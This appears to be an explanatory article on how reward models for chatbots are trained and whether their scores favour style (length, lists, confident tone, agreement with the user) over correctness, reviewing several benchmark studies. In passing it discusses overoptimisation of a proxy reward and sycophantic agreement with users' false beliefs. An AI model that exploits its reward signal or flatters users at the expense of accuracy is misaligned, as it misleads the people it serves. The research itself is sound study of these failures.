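# Reward models as proxies for response quality: style, substance and differences between users

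## What is a reward model, and what does its score stand for?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Companies that build chatbots train reward models on judgments, made by people or by other language models, of which of two responses is better. They then use the number where asking a person every time would cost too much.

Reward modelling developed within reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a system on people's preferences when nobody can write down a formula for good behaviour. Researchers first applied the method to simulated robots and Atari games, then to summaries of text, and by 2022 OpenAI had used it to turn GPT-3 into a model that follows instructions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the later training of a language model into instruction tuning,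 preference tuning, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Reward models are used mainly in preference tuning, because no program can check whether, for example, a letter of condolence is good. The score serves there as a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters.

### From a rater's choice to a number

A reward model is trained on comparisons between responses. A language model writes two or more responses to a prompt, and a rater picks the best. For InstructGPT, the instruction-following version of GPT-3, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses at a time (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Ranking four responses gives six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36. The reward model's training set covered about 33,000 prompts.

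Developers usually build the network from a language model. They replace the last layer, which predicts the next word, with a small layer that outputs one number for the whole text. That number is meaningless until training adjusts the network so that the chosen response in each pair scores above the rejected one.

The link between scores and choices comes from a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength, and the probability that a judge picks A over B is A's share of the two strengths added together. With each strength written as e to the power of a score r, the formula becomes:

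P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the rater actually made:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose response A scores 2 and response B scores 1. The difference is 1 and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a rater will pick A 73% of the time. A difference of 3 would raise that to about 95%, and equal scores would make it 50%. If the rater picks A, the loss is 0.31. If the rater picks B, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes B's score up and A's down, by a larger step than when the rater picks A. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

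### A scale with no fixed zero

Adding 5 to both scores makes them 7 and 6, but the difference is still 1, so the predicted chance is still 73%. The loss does not change either, so the two versions of the model fit any set of comparisons equally well.

Both responses in a training pair answer the same prompt, so the constant can differ from one prompt to the next. If we added 5 to the score of every response to a question about tax and subtracted 3 from the score of every response to a request for a poem, the model would fit the data just as well. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) defines two reward functions as equivalent when the difference between them depends only on the prompt, and shows that equivalent functions predict the same preferences. Ouyang and colleagues dealt with part of the problem by adding one constant to all scores, chosen so that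 answers written by their contractors averaged zero. This sets the general level of the scale, but the level for each prompt still depends on how training happened to turn out.

A score of 7 therefore means very little on its own. The formula gives a probability only for the gap between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Writers sometimes call a single score the probability that a response is good, as Lambert's textbook does in passing, but the formula doesn't support that reading. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that a developer who wants the probability that a single answer is correct, for instance to decide which questions to pass to another model, has to fit a further calibration step.

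Some reward models learn from grades instead of choices. Raters mark each response, say from 0 to 4, and the network learns to reproduce the mark. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, note that this training penalises scores that are too high or too low overall, and so pulls each prompt's average score toward the average mark its responses received. The lack of a fixed zero comes from training on preference pairs, which most reward models use.

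### What developers do with the score

In reinforcement learning, the language model under training (the policy) writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers rarely maximise the score alone. Rafailov and colleagues give the usual objective:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y a response, π the policy, and π_ref a frozen copy of the same model from before this stage of training. The first term is the average score. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the frozen copy, and it is zero when the two agree. β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving.

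A reward model is accurate only on text that resembles its training data, so the penalty keeps the policy's output close to such text. It also stops the policy from giving the same high-scoring answer every time. Ouyang and colleagues included it to limit overoptimisation, the stage at which the score still rises while true quality falls. Overoptimisation is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure loses its link to the goal once people optimise it as a target.

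The value of β strongly affects which policy is best under this objective. The best policy's probability for each response is the frozen copy's probability multiplied by e^(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. If the frozen copy writes the two responses with scores of 2 and 1 equally often, the best policy writes the first about 2.7 times as often as the second when β is 1, and about 22,000 times as often when β is 0.1. Adding 5 to both scores again changes nothing, because the rescaling cancels it.

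Rafailov and colleagues used the same algebra to remove the need for a separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, and the reward is implicit in how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the frozen copy's. Commercial systems can instead combine many scores. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains ChatGPT's models on a weighted set of reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them.

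In best-of-n, the policy writes n responses to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. The policy itself doesn't change. The kept responses can go straight to the user or become training data. In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues used them as training data. Nine reward models each picked their preferred responses to the same 8,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate copy of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, by DPO on each set of picks. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots, then voted on the results. The trained models' ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216, compared with 1178 for the model before this training. Only the reward model differed between the runs, so the choice of reward model determined whether the training improved the rating.

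Developers also use reward model scores to filter data, compare models and monitor deployed systems. The scores have no fixed zero, and whether this causes problems depends on the use.

| Use | What the developer does | Does the prompt's zero point matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Makes high-scoring responses more likely | Not for the best policy under the objective above |
| Best-of-n | Keeps the top response to one prompt | No |
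| Data filtering | Keeps the top share of responses to many prompts | Yes |
| Model evaluation | Compares two models' average scores | Not if both answer the same prompts |
| Monitoring | Follows the average score of live responses | Yes, when the mix of prompts changes |

If responses to coding requests tend to score higher than others and users start asking for more code, the average score of a chatbot's live responses rises even though no answer has improved. The same problem arises when comparing average scores between groups of users who ask different questions.

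Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how large these shifts are. On HelpSteer2, a public set of rated responses, the share of variance in human ratings that lies between prompts is about zero. For six widely used reward models, the share was between 34% and 64%. They also tested the effect of subtracting the shifts on the older HelpSteer set, where some prompts do have better responses than others. They kept the top 30% of responses by score, once with raw scores and once after subtracting each prompt's average score on a separate batch of responses. Subtraction did not change the rankings within prompts, but it made the selection worse for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Raw scores evidently carry some information about which prompts have good answers, even where the training loss did nothing to put it there. How much they carry will vary with the data, so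 a developer who filters across prompts has to check it against outside ratings.

### Judges and user behaviour

An LLM judge, a language model that a developer prompts to rate or compare responses, does the same job as a reward model. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two formally in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. A reward model maps one response to a score, while the judges they study choose between two responses. But a judge can also produce scores. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski asked two commercial models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, to grade each response ten times and averaged the grades, which gave a score much like a reward model's. These scores also shifted from prompt to prompt. A developer can change a judge's criteria by rewriting its instructions, whereas a reward model's criteria lie in its weights and change only with more training.

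The other kind of reward model is trained on what users do. The reward model in *WildReward* (2026) was trained on ordinary conversations between people and chatbots, with no annotated preference pairs. On standard tests it matched or beat conventional reward models, including some many times larger. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Such scores are based on the reactions of the people who asked the questions, but nobody told those people what to look for.

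### Style and substance

Substance is what a response says: its correctness, relevance, completeness and soundness. Style covers the features that can change while the content stays fixed, such as length, lists, bold text, tone, jargon and expressed confidence. Bharadwaj and colleagues give an example in reply to a question about the benefits of regular exercise. One version is a plain sentence:

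"Exercise benefits include better heart health, stronger bones, and improved mood."

The other sets out the same three benefits as a list:

The benefits of exercise are: 1) better heart health, 2) stronger bones, 3) mood elevation.

A reader learns the same from both, so a difference in score between them is a response to style.

A rewrite seldom changes style alone. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' example of length, the longer answer about exercise also recommends at least 30 minutes a day and mentions the stress hormone cortisol, neither of which is in the short one. Lambert contrasts a one-sentence answer about sleeping better with a heavily formatted one that adds advice about morning light and about what to do when lying awake. A rater who picks the longer answer may like the layout or may want the extra advice. Some features mix style and substance. Bharadwaj and colleagues study vagueness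 alongside length and list formatting, but a vague answer also differs in substance from a specific one because it makes different claims. Sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy, also changes the substance when the answer agrees with something false.

A preference label records which response won but not why, so it does not separate these cases. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) identifies the missing reason as a basic weakness of Bradley–Terry training.

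### Two substitutions

The score stands in for a rater's choice, and the rater's choice stands in for the reader's benefit.

Researchers have measured directly how well the first substitution works. The contractors of Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. Reward models trained on their choices predicted those same contractors' preferences 72.4% of the time, and the preferences of contractors left out of training 69.6% of the time. The models therefore predicted a contractor's choice about as well as another contractor would have, but still got more than a quarter of choices wrong. Frick and colleagues later found lower agreement on difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, where the best reward model they tested agreed with the voters 66.6% of the time and the best panel of LLM judges 68.6%.

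The second substitution is harder to test, because doing so requires a measure of benefit that doesn't depend on anyone's preference. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their contractors had not written the prompts and could only guess what the customer wanted. The contractors' choices also depended on their instructions. They put helpfulness to the user first during training, but the researchers told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the same person might rank the same two responses differently at each stage. Even when an answer can be checked, people don't always prefer the correct one. Frick and colleagues tested how well reward models predicted human preferences and how well they identified correct answers. Accuracy on preferences better predicted how Chatbot Arena's voters later rated the chatbots trained with those models, which the researchers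 explain by noting that correctness and human preference do not necessarily align.

When feedback comes from users, the person who rates an answer is the person who asked for it. But someone who asks how to treat a burn or word a contract clause usually presses the thumbs-up button right after reading the answer, before finding out whether the advice was any good.

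## Do reward models score style above substance?

The obvious test of whether a reward model favours long answers is to score many responses and check whether the scores rise with length, which they usually do. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran five reward models on RewardBench 2, a public test set. They found rank correlations between score and length of 0.27 to 0.61, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that every longer response scores higher. But when they padded correct answers to school maths problems, four of the five models became less likely to score the correct answer above a wrong one.

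The two results come from different data, so they don't contradict each other, but they show that a raw correlation is weak evidence of what a reward model responds to. Longer answers are often more complete, so a reward model that responded only to completeness would still give them higher scores on average. Other features can also vary with the one under study. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) give the example of a dataset whose most negative responses also contain the most typing errors. Comparing the average scores of positive and negative responses would then measure the effect of spelling as well as tone, and tone could appear to have a large effect on the scores of a model that is insensitive to it.

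Pooling responses to different prompts also distorts the correlation between score and length. Scores have no common zero across prompts, so the pooled correlation partly reflects which questions attract long answers. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 responses to the same prompt, the absolute value of the correlation averaged only 0.10 on open-ended requests and 0.08 on school maths.

A controlled test avoids these problems by changing a response's style while keeping its content as constant as possible, then comparing the scores of the two versions.

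### Why rewrite a response twice?

Reber and colleagues define the effect of a feature as the average change in score when the feature changes and everything else in the response stays the same:

effect = average of [ R(x, y with the feature) − R(x, y without the feature) ]

Here R is the score, x the prompt and y the response. The two versions of y form a counterfactual pair. Usually only one of them exists, so researchers have to create the other. Reber and colleagues used GPT-4o for this, instructing it, for example, to make a review negative and change nothing else. GPT-4o changed the tone but also corrected spelling mistakes, so the original and its rewrite differed in spelling as well as tone.

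Their method, RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), has the language model rewrite the text a second time to restore the original feature. The researchers then compare the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. GPT-4o cleans up the spelling in both, so they no longer differ in spelling.

To check this, the researchers looked at whether a film review begins with a vowel, which should not affect its score. They added typing errors only to the reviews that began with one. One of these began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and scored −7.6. The first rewrite, which began with "Great" and had no errors, scored −5.6, as did the second, which began with "It was great".

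- One rewrite: R(original) − R(first rewrite) = −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0
- Two rewrites: R(second rewrite) − R(first rewrite) = −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0

With one rewrite, starting a response with a vowel appears to lower its score by two points. Across the whole set, the one-rewrite estimate and the plain comparison of averages both moved further from zero as the researchers added more typing errors. The two-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

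Another test used a positive-sentiment classifier, whose output should not depend on length, in place of the reward model. It used film reviews selected so that length was increasingly correlated with positive sentiment. As this correlation grew, the plain comparison showed a large and growing effect of length, the one-rewrite estimate fell from near zero, and the two-rewrite estimate did not change.

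The side effects of rewriting cancel only if they are the same in both directions and add to the score independently of the feature under study. Spelling correction meets the first condition, but changes in information may not. A language model may add facts when told to lengthen an answer and drop them when told to shorten one, so the longer version can still contain more information after both rewrites. RATE's estimate of the effect of length would then include the value of those facts. Reber and colleagues also acknowledge that no ground truth exists for the quality of a rewrite, and that they judged it by reading examples.

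The researchers applied RATE to several leading reward models of 2024. Plain comparisons of averages gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. The researchers concluded that reward models' well-known preference for length might be mainly an artefact of uncontrolled evaluation. Their results also cast doubt on a reward model that NCSOFT had trained to correct several supposed biases of an earlier one, FsfairX, including its preference for length. Under RATE, the improvement on length was smaller than it first appeared, and the new model may have started to penalise complex answers.

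### Do people make the same choices?

A style effect on the score is not in itself a fault, because readers may like the same style. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore also showed the pairs to people. They used RATE to build pairs for five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, they generated questions expressing an opinion, such as whether modern art is "just lazy compared to classical techniques". The questions for vagueness concerned research on language processing, where a vague answer is plainly worse. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

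The researchers scored the same pairs with four reward models, all trained on a public preference dataset called Skywork, and computed two measures.

- **Skew** is the share of pairs in which the version with more of the feature gets the higher score.
- **Miscalibration** is the share of pairs in which the reward model and the human majority choose different versions.

Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. They scored the structured version higher in 89.5% of pairs, the largest skew of any feature. But they disagreed with the majority least often on structure, in only about 15% of pairs, because people chose the structured version about as often as the models did. The models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it only 33.7% of the time.

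The jargon results show why both measures are needed. The models chose the jargon-heavy version in 47.5% of pairs, which on its own suggests no preference. People chose it in only 20.9%, and miscalibration was over 50%. If the models had chosen at random at the same overall rate, they would have disagreed with people on about 49% of pairs, so their scores followed people's choices no better than chance. The same calculation makes the result for structure less reassuring. Two judges who each picked the list 89.5% of the time without reading the text would disagree on about 19% of pairs, so the 15% disagreement for structure reflects a shared liking for lists more than any agreement about when a list helps.

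Miscalibration was also over 50% for vagueness, where the models chose the vague version about 61% of the time. This result has two weaknesses. The researchers judged these pairs themselves because the questions needed expert knowledge. Also, in the example they print, the vague answer is a series of labelled topics while the specific one is continuous prose. If vague rewrites often took that form, layout would account for part of the effect, and rewriting twice would not remove that part.

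The human majority is also a rough standard. Bharadwaj and colleagues count a unanimous vote as full agreement and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds, so agreement cannot fall below 66.7%. Raters reached 71.9% on length, which means they were unanimous on only about one pair in six. A share measured on 100 pairs also has a margin of error of up to ten points either way. The 26-point gap between models and people on length is too large to be sampling error, but the 60.1% alone is barely distinguishable from an even split.

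Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested three commercial language models as judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The judges chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models chose it slightly less often than people did, so their result does not carry over to LLM judges, at least for flattery.

### When the more elaborate answer is wrong

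The two versions in these pairs are meant to be equally correct. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) instead sets style against correctness. Its 1,327 prompts cover general chat, maths, code and safety. For about four in five, GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the wrong response, so a reward model could not succeed on them by recognising the work of a stronger model. The exceptions are harmful requests, for which GPT-4o wrote the refusal and an uncensored version of Llama-3.1-8B wrote the harmful answer. For the chat prompts, the researchers induced GPT-4o to insert factual errors, and people checked that the errors were there. Unit tests and known solutions determined which code and maths answers were correct.

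For a chat prompt about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about quantum superposition, one reward model gave a correct one-sentence explanation a score of 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes the sentence false, lowered the score by 0.01, to 4.47. Adding an empty closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the false sentence raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66.

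Each correct or wrong response comes in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. That gives nine comparisons per prompt, which Liu and colleagues sort into three levels of difficulty.

| | Wrong, short | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct, short** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Correct, detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
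| **Correct, detailed with Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

A reward model that responded only to substance would have the same accuracy at all three levels. One that responded only to elaborate style would get 100% of the easy comparisons, half of the normal ones and none of the hard ones. Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. These four are from the top 20 at the launch of the benchmark in October 2024:

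| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 42.4 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 24.9 |
| BTRM_Qwen2_7b | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% | 56.2 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | −11.9 |

The Skywork model had the highest average accuracy. Its hard accuracy, measured when the correct answer is plainer than the incorrect one, was 46.6%, so a more elaborate style affected its scores about as much as correctness did. Its hard accuracy fell to 28.4% in maths and 30.7% in code, where style had more effect than correctness. SOLAR, by contrast, did better when the correct answer was the plainer one.

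In the normal column, where style is held equal, the best model still missed a quarter of the errors. When a reward model fails to detect the error, any difference in style can decide the comparison. Low hard accuracy may therefore come from weak error detection as much as from a strong preference for formatting.

The benchmark also has a weakness, because its hard chat comparisons set correctness against completeness as well as against style. GPT-4o made the short answers by summarising the detailed ones. In chat, the correct short answers average 40 tokens (word fragments), while the wrong answers with Markdown average 489. A reader might reasonably prefer a full answer with one error to a single correct sentence, depending on the error. In maths, the short answers are nearly half as long as the formatted ones, and a wrong result is wrong however much explanation surrounds it, so the low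 figures there are harder to attribute to this weakness.

Some reward models score correctness separately from other qualities, but that score does not always distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Nemotron-340B-Reward scores both correctness and verbosity. When Liu and colleagues plotted the two scores against each other, the correctness score separated right from wrong answers only in the safety prompts. In maths and code, right and wrong answers overlapped heavily.

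Among four reward models that differed only in their training data, those with higher hard accuracy in chat on RM-Bench produced chatbots whose ratings depended less on length and formatting. Across maths, code and safety tasks, RM-Bench accuracy correlated with the trained chatbots' performance at 0.55. With so few models, this correlation falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

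Researchers still use the benchmark. *AdaJudge* (2026), which proposes a new reward model design, reports the same three accuracies. But the launch figures describe models from 2024. Skywork has since released a second generation, which Fein and colleagues included in their tests.

### Newer reward models

Fein and colleagues chose five reward models: three second-generation Skywork models, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, and, for contrast, an older model built on the language model DeBERTa. One of the Skywork models led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time, and the others, except the DeBERTa model, were close to the top.

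The length test used two generated solutions to each of a set of school maths problems, one correct (171 words on average) and one incorrect (184 words). A language model then expanded the correct solution to about 477 words without changing the answer. A reward model with no length preference should pick the correct solution equally often before and after the expansion. The table shows the results of this test and two others.

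| Reward model | Correct answer wins, normal length | Correct answer wins, padded | Accuracy lost when the correct answer hedges (points) | Agreement with a wrong user | Agreement with a correct user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 | 58.3% | 99.6% |
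| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 | 30.8% | 89.3% |

**Length.** At normal length, the DeBERTa model did no better than chance. Padding raised its accuracy to 83.7%, although the padded answers were no more correct than before. The four newer models lost between 7.5 and 25 points. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues interpret the drop as an overcorrection. But some of the drop may have been deserved, because the small language model that wrote the padding, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, could have added mistakes or clutter.

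**Hedging.** The researchers compared direct answers ("The answer is...") with answers that began by admitting uncertainty. They argue that a correct answer should score above an incorrect one whether or not it hedges. Hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 points across the models. Averaged over four sets of questions, the five models scored the hedged correct answer above the confident wrong one between 28% and 53% of the time, so none did much better than chance.

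The size of the penalty for hedging hardly depended on the reward model's confidence in the answer, although high confidence could have justified a penalty. On school maths questions, Skywork-Qwen-8B scored the direct version of the correct answer above the hedged one 100% of the time when it ranked the question correctly and 99.7% of the time when it ranked it incorrectly. Wrong answers also mostly scored higher without a hedge. The exception was the AllenAI model, which scored the hedged wrong answer higher 62.6% of the time on a set of questions with plausible wrong answers.

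Fein and colleagues also attached the labels "low", "medium" and "high" confidence to correct answers, and checked whether the label a reward model scored highest correlated with its ability to pick out the right answer. The correlations ranged from about zero for DeBERTa to 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B.

To test whether reward models favour agreement with the user, the researchers added a suggested answer to the user's message. They kept only questions on which the reward model scored the correct answer highest without a suggestion, so an inability to identify the correct answer could not explain a switch to a wrong one. When the suggestion was wrong, the reward models still scored it highest in about 24% to 63% of cases. DeBERTa scored right and wrong suggestions highest at about the same rate. The AllenAI model did so for nearly every right suggestion and more than half of the wrong ones,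 and for 76% of the wrong ones on school maths.

Bharadwaj and colleagues found that their reward models favoured sycophantic responses no more than people did, but those responses praised the user or echoed the user's wording. Fein and colleagues tested whether a false statement scores higher when it matches what the user believes. The two results are compatible, because a reward model can reward agreement with a false belief without rewarding compliments.

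The score of an answer also depended on the order in which the question listed the options. DeBERTa's accuracy on school maths varied across the four positions with a standard deviation of 27.7 points. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the standard deviation was 7.6 points on school maths and 0.8 on a test of general knowledge. The order is part of the prompt, so this effect is separate from the style and substance of the response.

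**The style of particular language models.** Fein and colleagues asked whether reward models favour text that resembles the output of certain language models. For a language model m, they measured how probable m found each response and compared this with a panel of other language models:

s_m = log P_m(response | prompt) / length of the response in bytes

Δs_m = s_m − median of the same quantity over the other models

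A high Δs_m means the response is unusually typical of language model m. The researchers computed Δs_m for ten language models on 4,800 responses and correlated it with each reward model's scores. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. The researchers estimate that this corresponds to about 1% of the variation in the ranking of scores on average, and 4% to 16% for those individual models.

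These figures are raw correlations, so they have the weakness that RATE was designed to remove. If one language model tends to write better answers, text typical of that model will score higher even if style has no effect on the reward model's scores. The correlations are therefore consistent with reward models favoring familiar phrasing, but they don't establish it.

### Changing only the wording

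Some evidence points the other way. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built pairs of responses in which one meets a particular user's stated needs and the other avoids them. Because the same language model had written all the responses from two fixed sets of instructions, they worried that reward models might tell the two apart by phrasing alone. So they had another model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, rewrite every response with different vocabulary and sentence structure but the same meaning.

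The paraphrase hardly changed the accuracy of six reward models. Two improved slightly, and the largest shift, a loss of 2.1 points, was within the margin of error of about three points. If the models had relied on characteristic phrases, the paraphrase should have lowered their accuracy.

The paraphrase test is a narrow test of style, because a paraphrase changes the words but need not change length, layout or level of detail, the features that mattered in the other tests. Total accuracy can also stay the same when some choices change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Style also gave some indication of the right response in the original pairs. Ma and colleagues trained simple classifiers on style alone, using either the frequencies of common function words or measures such as sentence length and punctuation. These classifiers picked the right response 61% to 65% of the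 time. Before paraphrasing, the reward models were right between 59.5% and 68% of the time, not far above the classifiers, though the classifiers had the advantage of training on similar pairs.

The figures before paraphrasing also differ from the paper's main results. The largest Skywork model averages 68.5% in the main results but starts at 62.0% in the paraphrase test, a gap about three times the largest shift that paraphrasing produced. The paraphrase test is good evidence that exact wording has little effect on these models, but it provides no evidence about formatting or length.

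### How large is the effect, and in which direction?

The direction of the length effect differs between reward models. The DeBERTa model rewards length heavily. Most of the leading models of 2024 did so on RM-Bench, where longer answers also contained more information, but the RATE estimates for models of the same period were much smaller. The newer models penalise padding in maths. They might still reward length in conversation, where a longer answer can be more useful, and that would fit the positive raw correlations between length and their scores. None of these studies tested the same reward model on both padded maths solutions and rewritten chat responses, so this is still unknown. Subtracting a fixed penalty for length from every score could therefore make a newer model worse.

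The results on confidence are more consistent. All five models in Fein and colleagues' study penalised correct answers for hedging, and the newer ones did so more than DeBERTa, whose accuracy was already too low to fall much. Curating data to counter the preference for long answers evidently did not remove the preference for confident ones. Structure has the largest measured skew, but people also prefer structured answers, at least for the short questions that Bharadwaj and colleagues used.

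How much style sways a reward model depends heavily on how visible the difference in substance is. At the launch of RM-Bench, the best model averaged 95.7% on safety prompts, where the wrong response gives dangerous information or refuses a harmless request. It averaged 60.6% in maths and 54.5% in code, where a wrong answer can look much like a right one. Many older tests paired a response from a strong language model with one from a weak model, so the response with better content was usually also more polished. In best-of-n sampling, all the candidates come from the same policy and are similarly polished, and the reward model has to find the small error that makes one of them wrong.

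## Where does the preference for style come from?

A preference for style can enter a dataset in several ways at once. Raters may like a style or take it as a sign of quality. If better responses tend to have more of it, a reward model can learn to favor it even from raters who pay no attention to it. Language models also often write the responses, and sometimes produce the labels, so their tendencies can enter the data without any person choosing them.

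### Raters who trust a confident answer

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes from raters. They had several chatbots write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious. Crowdworkers were told to check claims on Wikipedia or Google and mark factual errors, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 responses themselves.

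| Hidden instruction | Responses with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three versions in the opposite order from the researchers. They reported fewer than a tenth as many errors as the researchers did in authoritative responses, but more than half as many in cautious ones. The researchers knew what they were testing, and cautious responses were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers' sample also has only about 60 responses per instruction, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could be chance. But the gap between the crowdworkers' 2.2% and the researchers' 24.6% is too large to be sampling error.

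A separate group rated overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered these ratings the most, while factual errors lowered them much less. Raters agreed most about refusals and least about factual errors, which take effort to check. Quality ratings rose with assertiveness ratings (a correlation of 0.68), although Hosking and colleagues note that good answers may simply seem more assertive.

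Another of their checks suggests that a first impression of a response affects how people judge its other qualities. They showed crowdworkers some responses that the same chatbot had written to a different request. These responses were irrelevant but no less accurate, and the instructions said to mark factual errors regardless of the request. The crowdworkers still marked more factual errors in them than in relevant ones. Instructions did have some effect, since people who had just gone through a list of possible errors gave overall ratings that followed those errors more closely.

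A confident tone can be a reasonable sign that a human expert is right, but it is a poor one with language models. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) found a correlation of only 0.064 between how assertive a model's text was and how certain the model was internally. Certainty is not the same as accuracy, but readers can learn almost nothing even about a model's certainty from its tone.

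### Do raters reward agreement?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined whether crowdworkers preferred responses that agreed with the user. They used HH-RLHF, a public dataset for which Anthropic asked crowdworkers to pick the more helpful of two responses. They described each pair of responses by 23 features and measured how well each feature predicted the crowdworker's choice. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features. Other things being equal, crowdworkers also preferred more truthful responses.

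Many people have since blamed human feedback for making chatbots flatter users. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) revisited the question. Unlike the earlier analysis, it distinguished justified from unjustified agreement, since agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. A language model graded how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. On a test set, its grades matched the majority of three human graders 92% of the time.

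In HH-RLHF, annotators preferred the more agreeable response in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. In all three datasets, the most common result was a tie in agreeableness.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
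| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the claim that annotators generally like flattery. This conclusion fits HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, where the gap nearly vanishes or reverses when the user is wrong about a moral or personal matter. It fits Chatbot Arena less well, since the gap there was larger for these invalid claims than for valid factual ones. Arena's voters are members of the public who judge answers to their own questions, so the disputed claim is often their own.

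If users' claims are usually valid, good answers usually agree with them, so a reward model may also learn to reward agreement in general.

### What seven datasets reward

Sharma and colleagues had to decide in advance which features to test, but in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used an algorithm to find them. For each pair of responses, they turned both into lists of numbers that encode their meaning and subtracted one list from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This is a small network that represents each difference using only a few features from a fixed set, here about four out of 32. A language model described each feature in words, and a regression estimated how much the feature changed a response's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

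Responses with structured formatting were more likely to win across the datasets. In LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), headings, lists and bold text raised the chance of winning by 19 points. In Community Alignment, writing paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered it by 48 points. The regression controlled for length, so differences in length do not explain these effects.

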